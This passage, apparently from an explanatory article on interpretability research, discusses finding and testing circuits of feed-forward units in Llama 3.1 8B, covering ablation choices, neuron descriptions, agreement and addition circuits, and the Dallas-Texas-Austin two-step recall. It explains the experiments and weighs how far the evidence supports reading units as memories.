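Those tests used mean ablation. Arora and colleagues repeated them with zero ablation, which sets every unit outside the circuit to zero, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But mean ablation keeps each unit's usual contribution, including the resting outputs that *RoShift* found in many SwiGLU units, while zero ablation removes it and can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. With mean ablation, a circuit for agreement can therefore leave out the units that establish that a verb comes next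 if their averages are enough to do so, even though the model still relies on those units.

The measure is also narrow because it compares only two forms of one verb. A circuit could score perfectly while the model gave both forms a tiny probability and a nonsense word a higher one. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, warns that looking only for smaller circuits with good task scores can produce misleading explanations. The post concerns models trained to have few nonzero weights, but the warning applies here too.

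### Few important units, many active ones

Readers can easily mistake a small circuit for a sparse layer. The following example uses four made-up units, the first of which was scored above. For simplicity, the gradient is the same with and without pairs.

| Unit | h on "The parents" | h on "The parent" | Gradient of m | Score with pairs | Score without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
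| B | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

All four units are active on both sentences, so there is no exact sparsity, but when the units are scored with pairs, unit A accounts for most of the total. Unit B has the largest value and pushes the output strongly towards "are", whatever the subject. Its average is 5, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged, while zero ablation would shift the balance between the verb forms by 1.5. Unit D matters more than unit C, but its value is a twentieth the size, so a cutoff on absolute size would drop D first.

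A dense layer can have a small circuit because most units contribute about the same to both sentences or have almost no effect on the two verb forms. The test holds all of these units at their averages. In tests by Szatkowski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B needed roughly 220,000 units per token to work normally on a range of tasks. That is compatible with a circuit of 200, because the circuit includes only the units that distinguish "is" from "are".

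Arora and colleagues suggest that the move to gated layers may have let models store more features without becoming less sparse. Their agreement experiments can't test this, because Llama and Gemma both have gated layers. Sparsity here means that few units matter to a behaviour, not that few are active.

### Two descriptions for each unit

Arora and colleagues interpreted the units in a circuit using a public database of descriptions from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The database covers every unit in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Language models wrote and scored the descriptions, much as in the explanation test. The circuit tables give each unit one description for its positive values and another for its negative values, so the analysis treats each unit as two possible memory slots.

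The inputs that make a unit strongly positive often have little in common with those that make it strongly negative. Unit 30.11158 (layer 30, unit 11158) has its highest values on the English pronoun "it" and its most negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Unit 19.12056 is strongly negative on English plural subjects such as "they". Its positive side responds, less cleanly, to what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. The automatic description of its negative side is only "direct references to objects or concepts", and Arora and colleagues had to read the example texts to notice the plurals.

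In sentences that begin like "The secretaries near the cars", the important units at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers, and many respond to grammatical number. The important units at "cars", just before the verb, are mostly in the last layers and respond to the form of the verb that comes next. The model therefore seems to use one group of units to register that the subject is plural and another to choose the verb.

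Some of the clearest single units are involved in addition. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, they found a unit whose score put a random sum with that last digit and a random sum without it in the right order at least 90% of the time. For answers ending in 7, unit 28.10436 reaches 99% through its negative values. Its description mentions years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents. A reader who had only this description would not guess that the unit helps with arithmetic, though the description isn't wrong.

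### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using cross-layer transcoders, the learned replacements for feed-forward layers introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps in the hidden units of the instruction-tuned Llama.

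They scored units without pairs, by their contribution to the five highest-scoring next tokens, and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. They removed 12 units by hand because they appeared in every task and at many positions. This left 257 units, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Units | Acting through negative values | Examples from the descriptions |
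|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 4 | the word in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 4 | the word in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 1 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 1 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | 3 | "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 0 | words ending in "un" |

More than half of the units, 13 of 23, act through negative values, so a positive-only rule would have missed them.

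To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the values of all units in a group by one factor between −4 and 4. A factor of 0 turns a unit off, and a negative factor reverses its contribution. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, while scaling the group for the general idea of a state did not change it. When they suppressed the two Texas units, 6.10965 and 21.3093, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

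A single unit from the "say a capital" group, 23.8079, had a strong effect across the set of 50 questions about different cities. Its values on these questions are negative. By scaling them by factors between 0 and 2, Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the unit helps carry out the second step, because the effect recurs on many questions and doesn't depend on extreme values.

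The evidence for the groups is weaker. Arora and colleagues knew the six categories from the earlier study and chose units to fit them, leaving 234 others unexplained. They also chose each group's factor separately, from a range wide enough to produce values the model might never reach without steering. Steering random groups of units just as strongly would show how easily the top answer changes.

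A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It uses an algorithm to sort the units into 64 groups by the input words they depend on and the answers they promote, then sets each group to zero. On the Dallas question, the unmodified model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group related to Dallas and Texas lowered this to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. Zeroing a group that promotes capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing most other groups had little effect, so the changes depend on which group is zeroed.

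The city-to-state step was less clear in another example. When Arora and colleagues zeroed a group related to Los Angeles and California, "Sacramento" still had a probability of 89%, compared with about 93% after zeroing most unrelated groups. Either the algorithm missed important units or the model has other ways to represent California. Zeroing the capital-city group worked here too, making "California" the top answer. In Qwen3 32B, zeroing a group for Austin and Dallas lowered "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%.

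### How much of the memory reading survives

These experiments support the claim of the memory reading that matters most in practice, which is that some units have a recognisable role and changing their values changes the answer in the direction that role predicts. A unit's role can be identified even when its value is negative, because the score shows whether the unit adds or subtracts its value vector and which answer this favours.

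But no single unit in this circuit is dedicated to the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. One of the "Dallas" units responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" units to words ending in "un". The units become specific to this question only in combination, while attention carries information from "Dallas" to the position of the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily, and the connections are even more numerous. Their best method needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring units for agreement to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

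The 12 units that Arora and colleagues left out also fit poorly with the idea that a unit is a memory that only some texts match. They describe these units as always active and therefore uninformative about any particular task, but the model may depend heavily on them. In a separate test, where the model had to state a user's gender, the published table lists seven of the 12, with average scores between about 3% and 14% of the total, among the largest in the table.

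A unit's place in one circuit also doesn't establish what the unit is for. Unit 30.936 appears both in addition and in a test where the model names the opposite of a word in nine languages. Its positive values work against the answer on sums ending in 1 and on questions in Russian, and its negative values support the answer on questions in English. The description of its positive side is about phrases that start with "here are".
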